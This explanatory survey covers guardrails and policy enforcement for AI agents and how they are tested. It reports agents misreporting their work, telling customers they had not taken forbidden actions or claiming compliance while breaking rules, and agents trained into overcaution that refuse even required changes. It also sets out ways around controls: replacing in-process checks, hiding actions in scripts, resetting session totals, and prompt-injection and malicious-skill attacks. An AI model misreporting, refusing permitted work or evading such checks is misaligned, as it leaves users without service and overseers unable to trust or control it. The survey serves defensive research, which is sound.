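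AgentGuard uses attribute-based access control, so its rules can depend on properties of a request such as the agent's identity, role and trust level, the tool and its arguments, the address the call would contact, and earlier events in the session. The server can allow a call, deny it, send it to a person for review, or ask a language model to judge it. Users create rules by writing them in a small language or filling in a form.

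The paper reports no experiments, so it doesn't show how many harmful calls AgentGuard stops or how many legitimate ones it blocks. In AgentGuard's design, the agent's side also reports the agent's role and trust level. Unless an operator verifies these independently, a rule that depends on them is only as reliable as the program that sends them.

Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) describes a broader set of tools, released in April 2026. The seven packages include a policy engine that checks each action before it runs. The engine accepts rules in Cedar, Rego (another policy language) or YAML, a common format for settings. It connects to each framework through that framework's own mechanism, such as callbacks in LangChain and plugins in Google's Agent Development Kit, so developers don't have to rewrite their agents.

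Microsoft reports that the engine makes 99% of its decisions in less than 0.1 milliseconds. The engine is stateless, meaning it keeps no record of earlier actions, so other software has to supply any history that a rule needs. Microsoft also claims that the toolkit addresses all ten risks on a list from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security. The post matches each risk to a feature, which is a useful guide to the toolkit but doesn't show that the features stop attacks.

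### A signed record of what an agent may do

An adapter connects the check to a framework, but the check still needs information about what each agent may do. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) proposes putting this information in a portable record called the Open Agent Passport. The record lists the agent's permitted capabilities and limits, such as charging customers up to $5,000 per transaction. A registry signs the record cryptographically, so changing it invalidates the signature.

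When the agent proposes a call, the hook first checks that the passport is active and includes the capability the call needs. It then finds the policy pack for that capability, a reusable set of rules. The pack for refunds, for example, denies any refund above the limit in the agent's passport, so two agents can share the same pack and have different limits. If the passport is invalid or no pack exists, the hook denies the call. Uchibeke has published 21 packs.

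The hooks still differ. Claude Code's `PreToolUse` hook runs before a tool call, while the passport's integration with the code editor Cursor uses `beforeShellExecution`. The name suggests that Cursor's hook covers only shell commands, so the same passport may protect less in Cursor.

The sample passport also sets a daily cap of $25,000, which the published rules can't enforce. Version 1.0 checks each call without keeping a running total, so an agent could exceed the cap with several smaller charges. Uchibeke acknowledges this weakness and plans to add totals in the next version. The option to ask a person for approval is in the specification but not yet in the software, so the company in the payment example would have to build that part itself.

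Uchibeke, who founded the company behind the passport, tested it with a public game in which players tried to talk a banking agent into unauthorized transfers. Players succeeded in 74.6% of 788 attempts under a permissive policy and in none of 879 under a restrictive one. But the paper describes the restrictive policy as having no capabilities and a limit of $0, so it would block every payment, legitimate or not. The result shows that persuading the model didn't get a call past the hook, but it doesn't show that the passport can distinguish bad payments from good ones.

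### When the check runs inside the agent's own process

A framework hook usually runs in the same process (a running program with its own area of memory) as the agent, where other code may be able to change it. If an agent can run Python inside that process, its code could replace the checking function with one that always returns "allow". *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) quotes Microsoft's own description of its toolkit as "application-level governance, not OS kernel-level isolation". *AgentKernel* promotes a rival design, but the limit is real, and Uchibeke's paper also assumes that nobody has compromised the framework.

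Moving the rules to another process helps only partly. AgentGuard keeps its rules on a separate server, and Microsoft's toolkit can run as a sidecar, a separate container beside the agent, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft releases open-source toolkit to govern autonomous AI agents*. This makes it harder for an attacker who controls the agent's process to edit the rules. In AgentGuard, though, the code that queries the server and enforces its decision still runs on the agent's side, where an attacker could bypass it.

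Hooks can also miss actions in ordinary use, without an attacker. Suppose a coding agent writes a script, `cleanup.py`, that commits code to a repository, and later runs it. The hook receives only a request to run `cleanup.py`, which looks harmless, and the commit happens in a new process that the hook doesn't monitor.

### Amazon's gateway and rules in plain English

A gateway avoids the problem of shared memory because it runs outside the agent. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells one as part of its agent platform, Bedrock AgentCore. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (March 2026), a policy engine attached to the gateway evaluates each request before the tool receives it. Security staff can change the rules without editing any agent's code.

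They can also write the rules in English and have the service convert them to Cedar. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* gives the example of letting a user called "refund-agent" process refunds under $500. Shortened, the Cedar version is:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"process_refund", resource)
when {
    principal.getTag("username") == "refund-agent" &&
    context.input.amount < 500
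};
```

The gateway denies any call that no `permit` rule matches. But this default gives no protection if someone writes a broad `permit` rule and forgets the `forbid` rule that should limit it.

The English has to be nearly as precise as the code. AWS advises authors to name the user, the tool and the condition, and warns against vague phrases such as "when the amount is reasonable" and ambiguous ones such as "A or B and C". Rewording alone wouldn't fix the airline's sentence about basic economy flights, because a call to `update_reservation_flights` gives the cabin the customer will have after the change, and Cedar can't look up the cabin of the existing booking.

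The gateway can also check content for prompt injection and sensitive data, a feature AWS announced in June 2026 in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy*. AWS's documentation describes what the product is meant to do, but it contains no measurements of how often converted rules are correct or how well the content checks work.

### Dogwood's conditions on earlier calls

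In August 2026, AWS released Dogwood, an open-source extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to earlier tool calls. This is enough for the payment rule, provided that approvals also go through the gateway. In the illustration below, a tool called `approve_payment` asks a manager and returns the answer:

```
// Illustration, with shortened names
permit (principal, action == Action::"send_payment", resource)
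when temporal {
    formerly within 1h Action::"approve_payment"::response{
        eventResource: resource,
        input.payee: context.input.payee,
        input.amount: context.input.amount,
        output.approved: true
    }
};
```

The rule permits a payment if, within the last hour, a manager approved the same amount to the same payee. A second rule would permit payments up to $1,000 without approval. A similar rule could enforce the airline's sentence by requiring an earlier lookup of the same reservation that returned a cabin other than basic economy. But like Soteria, Dogwood can't check whether a customer said "yes" unless a tool records it.

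As written, the payment rule lets the agent make the same payment repeatedly for an hour after a single approval. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* shows how to make an approval valid for one use, by requiring that no transfer has completed since the approval. Even then, if the agent sends two payments at the same moment, both will probably pass, because neither has completed when the gateway checks them.

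InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes the same problem with a spending limit. Suppose an agent may transfer at most $5,000 and sends three transfers of $2,000 at once. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three, because none has completed when each is checked, while a rule that adds up requested transfers denies the third. The two rules differ by one word, `response` or `request`, and a test that sends transfers one at a time wouldn't reveal the difference.

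The history also covers only one session, and the caller chooses the session's ID. AWS's *Temporal policies* warns that a caller can reset a count by starting a new session. The payment rule is fairly safe against this, because a new session contains no approvals and the gateway will refuse the payment. But a caller can get around a rule that forbids payments after a total of $5,000, because the new session's total starts at zero. Where the session ID isn't under trusted control, a rule that requires an earlier event is therefore safer than a rule that forbids an action because of an earlier event.

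Rules that search the history have other drawbacks. InfoQ reports that they can't be checked with Cedar's automated analysis, which can check the meaning of ordinary Cedar rules, and that decisions may take longer as the event log grows. AWS limits each policy engine to 25 such rules, each rule to three history-search operators, and each search to the last 24 hours. The gateway and its tools must also be in the same AWS account and region.

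These rules apply to any agent that uses the gateway, whatever its model or framework. But Dogwood uses the tool list to generate one action for each tool, and each rule refers to a tool and its fields by name. If another team's payment tool is called `transfer_funds` and has a field called `toAccount` instead of `payee`, someone has to rewrite the rule. An agent that has its own bank password, or a browser already logged in to the bank, can bypass the gateway and its rules.

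### What instruction files ask of coding agents

Coding agents are the hardest to check at the level of tool calls, because a single shell command can do almost anything. To find out which rules people want these agents to follow, *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied the instruction files for coding agents, named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, in 64 popular software projects. Language models split the files into 2,116 statements and labeled them, and people checked a sample of 100.

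Statements that require, forbid or set conditions on an action were classed as policies, and these make up 64% of the total (1,361). The rest describe the project. Of the policies, 1,127 concern something that software can observe, such as a file's contents or a command. The others cover matters such as how the agent should explain its reasoning.

About 74% of those 1,127 policies can't become rules without more context. Most of them need facts about the project. For example, "Run the full test suite before committing" means a different command in a Go project than in a JavaScript project. A smaller group, such as bans on updating software packages without approval, depends on the current task. Among policies about the order of events or the flow of data, 95% need more context.

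These figures come from coding projects and may not hold for an airline or a hospital. But they show a limit on sharing rules, because two projects with the same sentence in their instruction files can need different rules, even if they run the same agent on the same operating system.

### Rules that an agent writes and the kernel enforces

Zheng and colleagues' solution is to have the agent write the rules, since it already reads the project's files. Their system, ActPlane, gives it a small language for this purpose. A rule about tests in a JavaScript project could look like this:

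```
# Illustration, adapted from ActPlane's examples
rule test-first:
  kill exec "git" "commit"
    if AGENT unless after exec "npm" "test" exits 0
    since write "**/*.js"
```

Under one rule, ActPlane ends the `git` process if the agent tries to commit code and the tests haven't passed since the last edit to a JavaScript file. A rule can also use `block`, which refuses an action before it happens, or `notify`, which only sends the agent a message. A compiler turns the rules into settings for a Linux kernel program that checks each relevant event. Every program the agent starts inherits the agent's label, so the rule also applies to a commit made inside a script.

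An agent that writes its own rules could write weak ones, particularly if an attacker has misled it. In ActPlane, the operator therefore loads some rules before the agent starts, and the agent can't remove or weaken them. It can add stricter rules for itself and for any agents it starts, which inherit all of its rules. The kernel also rejects a new rule that would trigger an exception in an inherited one. In the worst case, a compromised agent has only the operator's rules. A company should load its rules about money or passwords in advance and leave only working habits, such as running tests, to the agent.

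### What ActPlane caught and what it missed

The study found 607 policies that a kernel check could enforce, and a model translated all of them into rules that compiled, for about three cents each. But two thirds of the resulting clauses only notify the agent and don't prevent anything.

To test enforcement, Zheng and colleagues took 38 of these policies and generated five recorded runs for each, two that followed the policy and three that broke it. They replayed each run and let an agent continue after any intervention. They then used a language model to judge whether the outcome was right.

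| System | Violations put right, of 114 | Compliant runs handled wrongly, of 76 |
|---|---|---|
| A language model judging each tool call | 44 | 28 |
| Text patterns applied to tool calls | 38 | 28 |
| Tracking of data between tool calls | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane with only a generic error | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane with an explanation | 86 | 18 |

The three systems that check tool calls did about as well as ActPlane when the agent broke a rule directly, but they caught almost nothing when the forbidden action was hidden in a file that looked harmless. The last two rows use the same kernel check, so the difference between them shows how much the explanation matters. The explanation may also account for the extra mistakes on compliant runs, because an agent is more likely to obey a mistaken refusal when the refusal is clear. Nearly all of those mistakes came from rules the model had written too broadly.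 Interfering with 18 of 76 legitimate runs would annoy many programmers.

In a separate test on 361 office and personal-assistant tasks, a model wrote rules from each task's description before the agent started. ActPlane prevented 78 of the 106 unsafe outcomes that occurred without it, but intervened in 16% of the tasks that were safe without it. Some of the 28 misses involved harmful chat messages or file contents. In others, the agent changed a database or uploaded a file inside a separate service, where ActPlane couldn't observe the change. A rule that matches the command `git` would also miss another program that does the same job.

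Checking at this level adds little time. ActPlane slowed a replay of an agent's work by 1.9% and a demanding build of the Linux kernel by up to 8.4%.

### Shared rules with different labels

Another way to share rules is to write them about kinds of data instead of particular commands. *Tether*, the system that proves properties of policies in Lean, runs each shell command in a disposable copy of the file system. It uses the command's requests to the kernel to work out whether the command read, copied or uploaded something, and keeps the changes only if the policy allows them. For example, Tether lets an agent upload a status report. If the agent then copies a confidential inventory into the report, Tether treats the report as confidential too and refuses the same upload command.

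Dogwood can't follow data in this way because it records events and doesn't keep labels on files. A Dogwood rule would have to describe each copying step, and a chain with more steps than the rule describes could get around it.

Tether used the same 24 rules for every task in two collections of programming and system administration work. The rules stopped all 344 attacks whose actions Tether could trace, and wrongly stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless runs. The researchers had refined the rules on runs from these collections, so new tasks would probably produce more errors. The rules also relied on the researchers to specify, for each task, which files were sensitive and which addresses the agent could contact.

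### One payment rule for three agents

The company's three agents illustrate what remains to be done, assuming that `send_payment` is behind the gateway and that the browser and the command line run on the same machine as the agent that uses them.

| How the agent pays | What a hook sees | What the gateway sees | What the kernel sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls `send_payment` | The payee and the amount | The payee and the amount | A connection to the gateway |
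| Uses the bank's website | Clicks and typed text | Nothing | The browser's connection to the bank |
| Runs a shell command | The text of the command | Nothing | The program and its connection to the payment service |

For the agent that calls the tool, the rule compares the `amount` argument with 1,000. For the browser agent, someone has to identify the click that confirms a payment and find the amount on the page or in text the agent typed earlier. The shell agent might run `python pay.py invoices.csv`, which contains no amount. The kernel can detect that the program contacts the payment service, but encryption normally hides the amount.

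Removing the extra routes may be easier than writing three versions of the rule. The company could use a kernel or network rule to block the agents' machines from the bank and the payment service, and keep the payment credentials behind the gateway. All three agents would then have to call `send_payment`, and one rule would cover them. The browser agent and the command-line agent would need a new tool and revised instructions. If the company can't make those changes, it could set the $1,000 limit in the bank account itself, where all three routes end.

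## Moving a guardrail to a different agent and what the tests show

Researchers use the word "transfer" for at least four different changes. An airline with a working guardrail might:

- give the same agent a new model, such as Claude instead of GPT
- move the agent to a new framework or control loop, the program that decides what the model reads and when its tool calls run
- connect new tools, so that `update_reservation_flights` gives way to another supplier's `change_itinerary`
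- extend the guardrail to a new policy domain, such as hotel bookings

A new model makes different mistakes and may react differently to a refusal. A new framework can make some actions invisible to the guardrail or record them in another format. New tools break any rule that refers to the old names and arguments, and in a new domain the rules themselves may be wrong. If several of these change at once, nobody can tell which one caused a failure. For example, the framework, tools and policy all changed when AGrail's memory moved from a web agent to a hospital agent.

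### A new model in the same agent

GPT 5.4 wrote PolicyGuide's workflow graph for the airline, and Kang and colleagues gave it unchanged to agents running on other models. Pass^4 rose from 72% to 78% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 48% to 68% with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Claude's gain is three tasks out of 50. Claude scored the same with the older PolicyGuard, which has no graph, so there is no sign that the graph itself helped it. The graph probably helped Gemini, which reliably completed 12 of the 26 tasks that require a change, compared with 6 under PolicyGuard and 6 with no guardrail.

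The tools, policy and task loop stayed the same, but the verifier changed along with the agent, so Claude checked the Claude agent and Gemini checked the Gemini agent. The experiment therefore tests whether other models can use GPT's graph, not whether a complete guardrail works on a new agent. Kang and colleagues did not test, for example, what happens when an airline switches its agent to Claude but keeps GPT 5.4 as the verifier.

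NOMOS gives a cleaner test, because it has no verifier model to change. Yu and colleagues ran the same airline rules with Llama-3.3-70B as the agent. The share of state-changing calls that broke a rule fell from 86.9% (359 of 413) to 7.1% (2 of 28), and the agent completed significantly more tasks.

The rules stop Llama's violations too, but the agent also made 93% fewer changes. Compliant changes also fell, from 54 to 26. Refusing is the right response in nearly half of the airline tasks, so an agent can pass more of them by doing less. The violation rate alone doesn't show how useful Llama is under these rules.

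Moving the rules to the new model also carried over a gap in the policy, which permits payments to anyone the customer has paid before. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, no attack on Llama achieved its goal, but in 11 of 140 attempts the agent sent the attacker's payment to a previous payee. The first agent, on Gemma, did this in only 8 of 288 attempts, so a weakness that looks minor with one model can matter more with another.

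### SkillSonar on three other models

Some agents load skills, which are packages of instructions, scripts and other files for a particular kind of task. A malicious skill can lead the agent to leak a password or damage code while it does the user's work. *Defense-as-Skill* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) presents SkillSonar, a defense that is itself a skill. Under its instructions, the agent assigns each proposed action one of four risk levels, then goes ahead, narrows the action, asks the user or finds a safer way. The agent applies these instructions to itself and can ignore them, as it can with AGENTGUARD's.

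Yang and colleagues used an automated search to improve the text of the skill. The search tested a GLM-5 agent using 95 attacks and 11 harmless tasks, had a model edit the skill in response to the failures, and favored versions that stopped attacks without disrupting useful work. It tried about 31 versions. The researchers then gave the best one to agents on three other models, with no further tuning.

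The table covers new attacks of the kinds used in the search. The task score measures how well the agent completed the user's original task despite the malicious skill.

| Agent's model | Attack success, without → with SkillSonar | Task score, without → with SkillSonar |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 (used in the search) | 48.2% → 10.4% | 81.1% → 77.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 41.7% → 19.9% | not given → 79.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% → 9.6% | 76.4% → 73.0% |
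| GPT-5.4 | 58.8% → 1.9% | 73.1% → 53.3% |

Judged by attack success alone, the skill works best on GPT-5.4, but that model also loses the most useful work. Its score on harmless tasks fell too, from 79.3% to 72.4%, while the scores of GLM-5 and Claude did not fall.

The choice of model for the search seems to matter little. With a guardrail tuned on Kimi-K2.6, the attack success rate on GLM-5 was 11.2%, compared with 10.4% for one tuned on GLM-5.

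Installing SkillSonar also requires adding an instruction that tells the agent to consult it before doing anything else, because agents normally choose skills that match the user's request, and a safety skill rarely does. Without this instruction, 40.0% of attacks on GLM-5 still succeeded.

### The same guard in another framework

Yang and colleagues also ran SkillSonar in two agent programs, Claude Code and OpenClaw, with the same skills and tasks. Only the host program and how it connects tools differed.

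| Agent's model | Attack success in Claude Code | Attack success in OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 48.2% → 10.4% | 59.6% → 24.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% → 9.6% | 54.2% → 26.5% |

The SkillSonar paper concludes that the guard generalizes across agent programs. It helps in both programs tested, but more than twice as many attacks get through in OpenClaw as in the other. The experiment doesn't explain the difference. OpenClaw may load skills at a different point, connect tools differently or give the model other standing instructions. A company that moved SkillSonar to OpenClaw and relied on the figures from the other program would badly underestimate its risk.

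This does test a new framework, but with written instructions rather than an outside check. The evidence for outside checks is thinner. *guardscope* (2026) measures which actions such checks cover, and uses two independently written agent programs, Pi and OpenClaw, so that the results don't depend on one program's code. However, all the main experiments ran on Pi, and only one gateway design also ran on OpenClaw.

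*GuardianAgentBench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in three frameworks (LangChain, LlamaIndex and Vectara) on 580 scenarios. It built guardrails only in LlamaIndex, where they corrected 19.9% of the agents' failures with a false positive rate of 0.5%. Those are good results for simple checks on tool calls, but they don't show whether the same guardrails would work in LangChain.

### AgentDoG: one guard model for thousands of tools

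A developer can train one guard model on the records of many agents instead of moving rules from agent to agent. *AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, does this with models of four to eight billion parameters. The guard model reads a complete trajectory and classifies it by whether the agent did anything unsafe at any step. A second version also identifies where the risk came from, what the agent did wrong and what harm could follow.

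All the training data are synthetic. For each trajectory, software picks one of 8 sources of risk, one of 14 kinds of failure and one of 10 kinds of harm, and sets whether the agent will notice the danger. A language model plans a task around these choices. Models then write the user's request, the agent's actions and the tools' outputs, so no real tool runs. The researchers generated more than 100,000 trajectories with about 10,000 tools from public collections, and about 52% of generated trajectories passed the quality checks.

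The main test, ATBench, has 500 trajectories, half of them unsafe. Its tools come from a separate library of 2,292, none of which appear in the training data, so it directly tests how the guardrail handles new tools. However, the same procedure generated the training and test trajectories, so the risk categories and the style of the records stayed the same.

The four-billion-parameter version of AgentDoG classified 92.8% of these trajectories correctly, compared with 61.6% for the model it started from and 90.0% for GPT-5.2. Its precision and recall imply that it missed 11 of the 250 unsafe trajectories and flagged 25 of the 250 safe ones. On two collections built by other researchers, it scored 91.8% (R-Judge) and 80.4% (ASSE-Safety), and it missed nearly a quarter of the unsafe cases in ASSE-Safety. New tools alone seem to reduce AgentDoG's accuracy very little, but records from an unfamiliar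 source sometimes reduce it more.

AgentDoG can't replace a guardrail for one company's policy. It checks for general kinds of harm, and its training wouldn't cover a specific rule such as an airline's ban on changes to basic economy flights. The tests also used finished trajectories, so they don't show how well it would stop a payment before it goes through.

### UniGuard: the same case in several formats

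An attempt to obtain protected data can appear as a plain request, as a tool call deep in an agent's log, or as a message from one agent to another. A guard model trained on requests may miss the other two. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a language model to rewrite 1,000 cases from public safety datasets as conversations, logs of single agents, and logs of several agents working together. The logs imitate the formats of frameworks such as LangChain, CrewAI and AutoGen. This produced 8,482 training examples, about 70% of them agent logs.

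They used these examples to train a small model of 0.6 billion parameters, which had previously learned to judge only prompts and responses. Training minimizes a sum of three terms:

L = L_class + 0.3 · L_contrast + L_calibration.

The first term penalizes wrong labels. The second pulls together the model's internal representations of the same case in different formats, if those versions have the same label, and pushes the representations of other cases away. The third compares c, the model's confidence in its verdict on one version, with r, the average probability it assigns to the correct label on the other versions.

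Differences of up to 0.05 between c and r carry no penalty. Beyond that, the penalty for overconfidence (c above r) is twice the penalty for underconfidence. If c is 0.95 and r is 0.60, the penalty is 0.2 × (0.95 − 0.60 − 0.05)² = 0.018. If the values are swapped, it is 0.009. Pham and colleagues chose this asymmetry because a guardrail can send a doubtful case to a person, while nobody reviews a confident mistake.

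The table gives F1 scores on three benchmarks that the training data did not include. PolicyGuardBench has no connection with Kang and colleagues' PolicyGuard.

| Benchmark | What is new | Starting model | UniGuard | UniGuard without L_contrast | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | Log format, tools and tasks | 9.8 | 66.4 | 42.6 | 66.5 |
| PolicyGuardBench | Written policies for agents | 4.3 | 64.8 | 37.6 | 81.8 |
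| DynaBench | Policies that users define | 56.7 | 74.9 | 64.4 | 76.9 |

The improvements over the starting model are very large, mainly because that model flagged almost nothing in agent logs. UniGuard's main results don't include precision or recall, and without them the F1 of 66.4 on ATBench is weak evidence that the trained model can tell safe logs from unsafe ones. In the version of ATBench that *AgentDoG* describes, half the trajectories are unsafe, so a model that flagged every trajectory would get an F1 of 66.7.

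The ATBench scores in the two papers also don't match. AgentDoG's smallest model has an F1 of 93.0 in its own paper and 71.1 in UniGuard's, while GPT-5.2 has 90.7 in the first and 66.5 in the second. The two teams probably used different versions of the benchmark or different prompts, so the guard models' scores aren't comparable across the papers.

The best evidence that UniGuard handles new formats comes from a smaller analysis. For each example, Pham and colleagues used the model's internal representations to find the most similar example in a different format. The two examples came from the same case 39.5% of the time, compared with 2.7% for the starting model. This shows that UniGuard often represents a case similarly across formats, but not that it reaches the same verdict.

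Pham and colleagues do not claim that UniGuard can handle entirely new tools, policies or domains, and its results on written policies support that caution. When they added training examples based on PolicyGuardBench's own policies, its score on that benchmark rose from 64.8 to 70.3, but the other two scores hardly changed. A model specialized for such policies reached 87.6.

### Converting the records instead

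The guard model has less to learn if other software first converts every agent's records to one format. Shang and colleagues describe HazardAuditor, a 2026 system that converts events from different computer-use agents in this way and trains a guard model on the result. In 2025, Huang and colleagues proposed a "foundational guardrail" with an adapter between the guard model and the different planners whose output it checks. According to *DRAFT* (2026), the guardrail's training data come from AuraGen, a generator that writes harmless trajectories, inserts labelled risks of a chosen difficulty and filters the results with another model.

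With an adapter, developers can move a guard to a new framework by writing one translation instead of retraining the guard. But the adapter can't supply information that the framework never recorded.

### Using compiled rules to train the agent

Rules compiled to block an agent's actions can also help train the agent. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) does this with the rules from NOMOS, which Yu also worked on. The agent, which ran on the small open model Qwen3-8B, first attempted AgentDojo tasks with and without injected attacks. Software then replayed each run through the rules to find the calls they would have blocked.

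Yu first trained the model on successful, compliant runs, then built 113 pairs of runs. In each pair, one run completed a task without a violation, and the other broke a rule on the same task and ended right after the forbidden call. Yu then used direct preference optimization, a standard method, to train the model to prefer the compliant runs.

On new tasks under attack, with the rules switched off, the share of runs with a violation fell from 37.2% to 10.3%, and successful attacks fell from 12.4% to 0.5%. The agent completed slightly more tasks than before training. When Yu used failed runs that broke no rule as the bad examples, 31.9% of runs still had a violation, so most of the improvement came from the rules' verdicts rather than from preference training in general.

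Yu also tested whether what the agent learned carries over to another policy. Training only on banking and travel tasks reduced the agent's violations on office tasks, which have their own rules, from 34.8% to 16.7% of runs. Training that included office tasks reduced them to 14.1%. However, the improvement was mostly in tools that the office and travel tasks share. Violations with the email tool fell from 16.1% of runs to zero, while violations with the file deletion tool, which only the office tasks have, rose from 3.9% to 8.3%. The evidence for transfer to new tools is therefore much weaker than the overall figure suggests.

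The agent learned, in part, to avoid certain tools altogether. Its success rate on travel tasks that require a change fell from 64.3% to zero. The same kind of training on airline tasks produced an agent that made no changes in 60 conversations. It still passed 31.7% of them, compared with 21.7% for the untrained model, because refusing is often the right answer.

Faulty rules also distort training. In 26 successful runs, the rules rejected the change the user had asked for, so Yu's filter dropped these runs from the examples of good behavior. Yu recommends replaying the rules over recorded runs before training to find such mistakes. Yu also keeps the rules in force after training, when they intervened in 8.8% of runs, down from 39.2% before.

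### A test that would isolate the control loop

The table sorts the main results by what each test changed.

| Test | What changed | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| PolicyGuide with Claude and Gemini | The models of the agent and the verifier | Graph, loop, tools and policy |
| NOMOS with Llama | The agent's model | Rules, loop, tools and policy |
| SkillSonar on three other models | The agent's model | Skill, framework and tasks |
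| SkillSonar in OpenClaw | The framework and how it connects tools | Skill, models and tasks |
| AgentDoG on ATBench | The tools | Guard model, risk categories and style of record |
| UniGuard on ATBench | Log format, tools and tasks | Guard model |
| UniGuard on the other two benchmarks | Policies and records | Guard model |
| Yu's office tasks | Rules, tasks and some tools | Agent's starting model and loop |

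A guardrail that is supposed to work with agents of any design needs a test that changes only the control loop. The model, policy, tools, tasks and guardrail would stay fixed, including the verifier's model if there is one. The agent would run in at least two loops, such as one where it calls a tool, reads the result and chooses the next call, and one where it receives all the relevant data at the start and returns a complete list of actions.

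Each loop has to run both with and without the guardrail. If V is the violation rate, the guardrail's effect in a loop is

E(loop) = V(loop, no guardrail) − V(loop, guardrail).

The result to report is the difference in E between the loops. If it is close to zero, the guardrail prevents about as many violations in one loop as in the other. The unguarded runs are needed because a low violation rate might only mean that the loop itself prevents violations. The same calculation works for false refusals and completed tasks.

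*The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) comes closest to this design. Four open models each handled 156 cases in a simulated bank, with the same tools and written policy, in five setups. One was a pipeline, in which software looked everything up in advance and the model returned all its actions at once. The other four were loops in which the model called one tool at a time: a plain loop, one where the agent had to search for the policy, one with a long customer history, and one with a reviewer, a second copy of the agent's model that checked each state-changing call and each message to the customer.

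How much the setup mattered depended on the model. One model handled 93.6% of cases correctly with the reviewer and 82.1% when it had to search for the policy, while another model's score varied by less than two percentage points across all five setups. The reviewer cut violations from 9.6% to 6.4% of cases without adding false refusals. Depending on the model, it raised the share of cases handled correctly by anywhere from zero to 8.3 percentage points.

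But Huyut added the reviewer to only one of the two kinds of control loop, so one of the four results that the test needs is missing:

| Cases handled correctly, all models | No reviewer | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain tool loop | 88.8% | 92.1% |
| Pipeline | 90.5% | not tested |

The reviewer might help less in the pipeline, which already runs the identity and screening checks, or it might help more because it could see all the planned actions together. No published study appears to have run the full test with a guardrail. *Mingbird* (2026) describes a benchmark that could be used for it, the CAIS Arena, which runs one model in six agent frameworks on a shared tool server.

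The score has to come from the calls that the agent executed, because in about 26% of violations in Huyut's experiment, the agent told the customer that it had not taken the forbidden action. The test also needs many cases, since even with 3,120 conversations, Huyut could not establish that the effect of the setup differs between models (p = 0.07). Adding the reviewer to the pipeline would take 624 more conversations, but detecting a small difference between the two loops would probably take a larger set of cases.

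## How to test a guardrail and read the results

Thousands of test runs are of little use if nobody knows which actions broke the policy. A good test therefore starts with labels and proceeds in this order:

1. People label a set of actions as permitted or forbidden, without seeing the guardrail's verdicts.
2. The guardrail judges the same actions, and the testers count the violations it misses and the permitted actions it refuses.
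3. The agent works through complete tasks, with the guardrail on and with it off.
4. The agent repeats every task several times.
5. The testers measure how much time and money the guardrail adds.

### Labels that don't depend on the guardrail

To label an action, a person needs the policy, the proposed tool call and the facts at that moment, such as the type of ticket. The labeler should not see the guardrail's rules, because a rule based on a misreading of a clause can make that misreading look natural. Two people should label the same sample separately, since their disagreements may show that the policy is ambiguous. In the audit by Yu and colleagues, more than half of the disagreements came from different readings of the confirmation clause.

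The agent's own account of a run can't replace these labels. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents follow long workplace handbooks, reports that nearly every failed run ended with the agent confidently stating that it had complied, often citing the sections it had broken. In every run the researchers examined of one task, GPT-5.5 revoked an employee's access, requested the final pay and announced the departure on Slack, when it should have paused and escalated the request to process the departure.

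Automatic scores need checking too. AgentDojo scores one of its Slack attacks by the calls the agent attempts, even if those calls never run. For an agent on Llama-3.3-70B protected by NOMOS, the reported attack success rate on the Slack tasks was 10.5%, but Yu and colleagues found that NOMOS had refused every malicious call in the attacks counted as successful.

Labels on an unguarded agent's actions show how often the agent breaks the policy. Testing whether a guardrail would detect those violations requires running it on the same actions.

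### ShieldAgent-Bench: labelled runs of a web agent

Chen and colleagues built ShieldAgent-Bench to test this kind of judgment. They started with 960 instructions for a web agent on six sites, including a shop, a maps site and GitLab. For each instruction, they recorded a run that followed the policy. They then used two attacks on the agent to produce runs that broke at least one rule. One plants misleading examples in the agent's memory, and the other hides misleading elements in a web page.

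The guardrail receives the policy and a recorded run, and must classify the run as safe or unsafe and identify any rules it violates. Human annotators reviewed each run's label and list of broken rules. The unsafe runs cover seven kinds of risk, such as accessing restricted data or inventing information.

The paper gives the dataset's size as 2,000 pairs of instructions and runs in one place and 3,000 in another, and elsewhere counts 3,110 unsafe runs. One safe run and two unsafe runs for each of the 960 instructions would make 2,880 runs, of which 1,920 are unsafe. The 2,000 and 3,000 may therefore be rounded counts of the unsafe runs and of all runs, but the count of 3,110 unsafe runs doesn't match either total.

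ShieldAgent's accuracy of 91.1% reflects both unsafe runs it missed and safe runs it wrongly flagged, which the table shows separately. Chen and colleagues don't report the share of unsafe runs missed, so the table gives estimates calculated from their other figures. These estimates assume that the test for each attack contained equal numbers of safe and unsafe runs.

| Guardrail | Safe runs wrongly flagged | Unsafe runs missed (estimate) | Broken rules identified |
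|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with the whole policy | 7.1% | 44% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o asked about each rule in turn | 16.6% | 20% | 72.0% |
| GuardAgent | 12.5% | 21% | 63.0% |
| ShieldAgent | 4.8% | 13% | 90.1% |

GPT-4o, given the whole policy, raised fewer false alarms than GuardAgent but missed about twice as many unsafe runs. A single accuracy score would not show this tradeoff, and a hospital and a shop might choose differently between the two. ShieldAgent did better than the others on both measures. The 90.1% recall in its abstract is for broken rules, not unsafe runs.

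The benchmark may favour ShieldAgent slightly. The attacks targeted rules already extracted from the policy documents, so the test is unlikely to cover clauses that the extraction missed.

### Why most blocks can be wrong

Test sets usually contain a far higher proportion of violations than ordinary work does. For example, about half the cases in EICU-AC and Mind2Web-SC are forbidden. This matters because a guardrail can falsely refuse only permitted actions, and nearly all actions in ordinary work are permitted.

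Suppose a guardrail catches 94% of violations and blocks 8% of permitted actions. The table shows how it would handle 10,000 actions in a balanced test, where half are violations, and in ordinary work, where 1% are.

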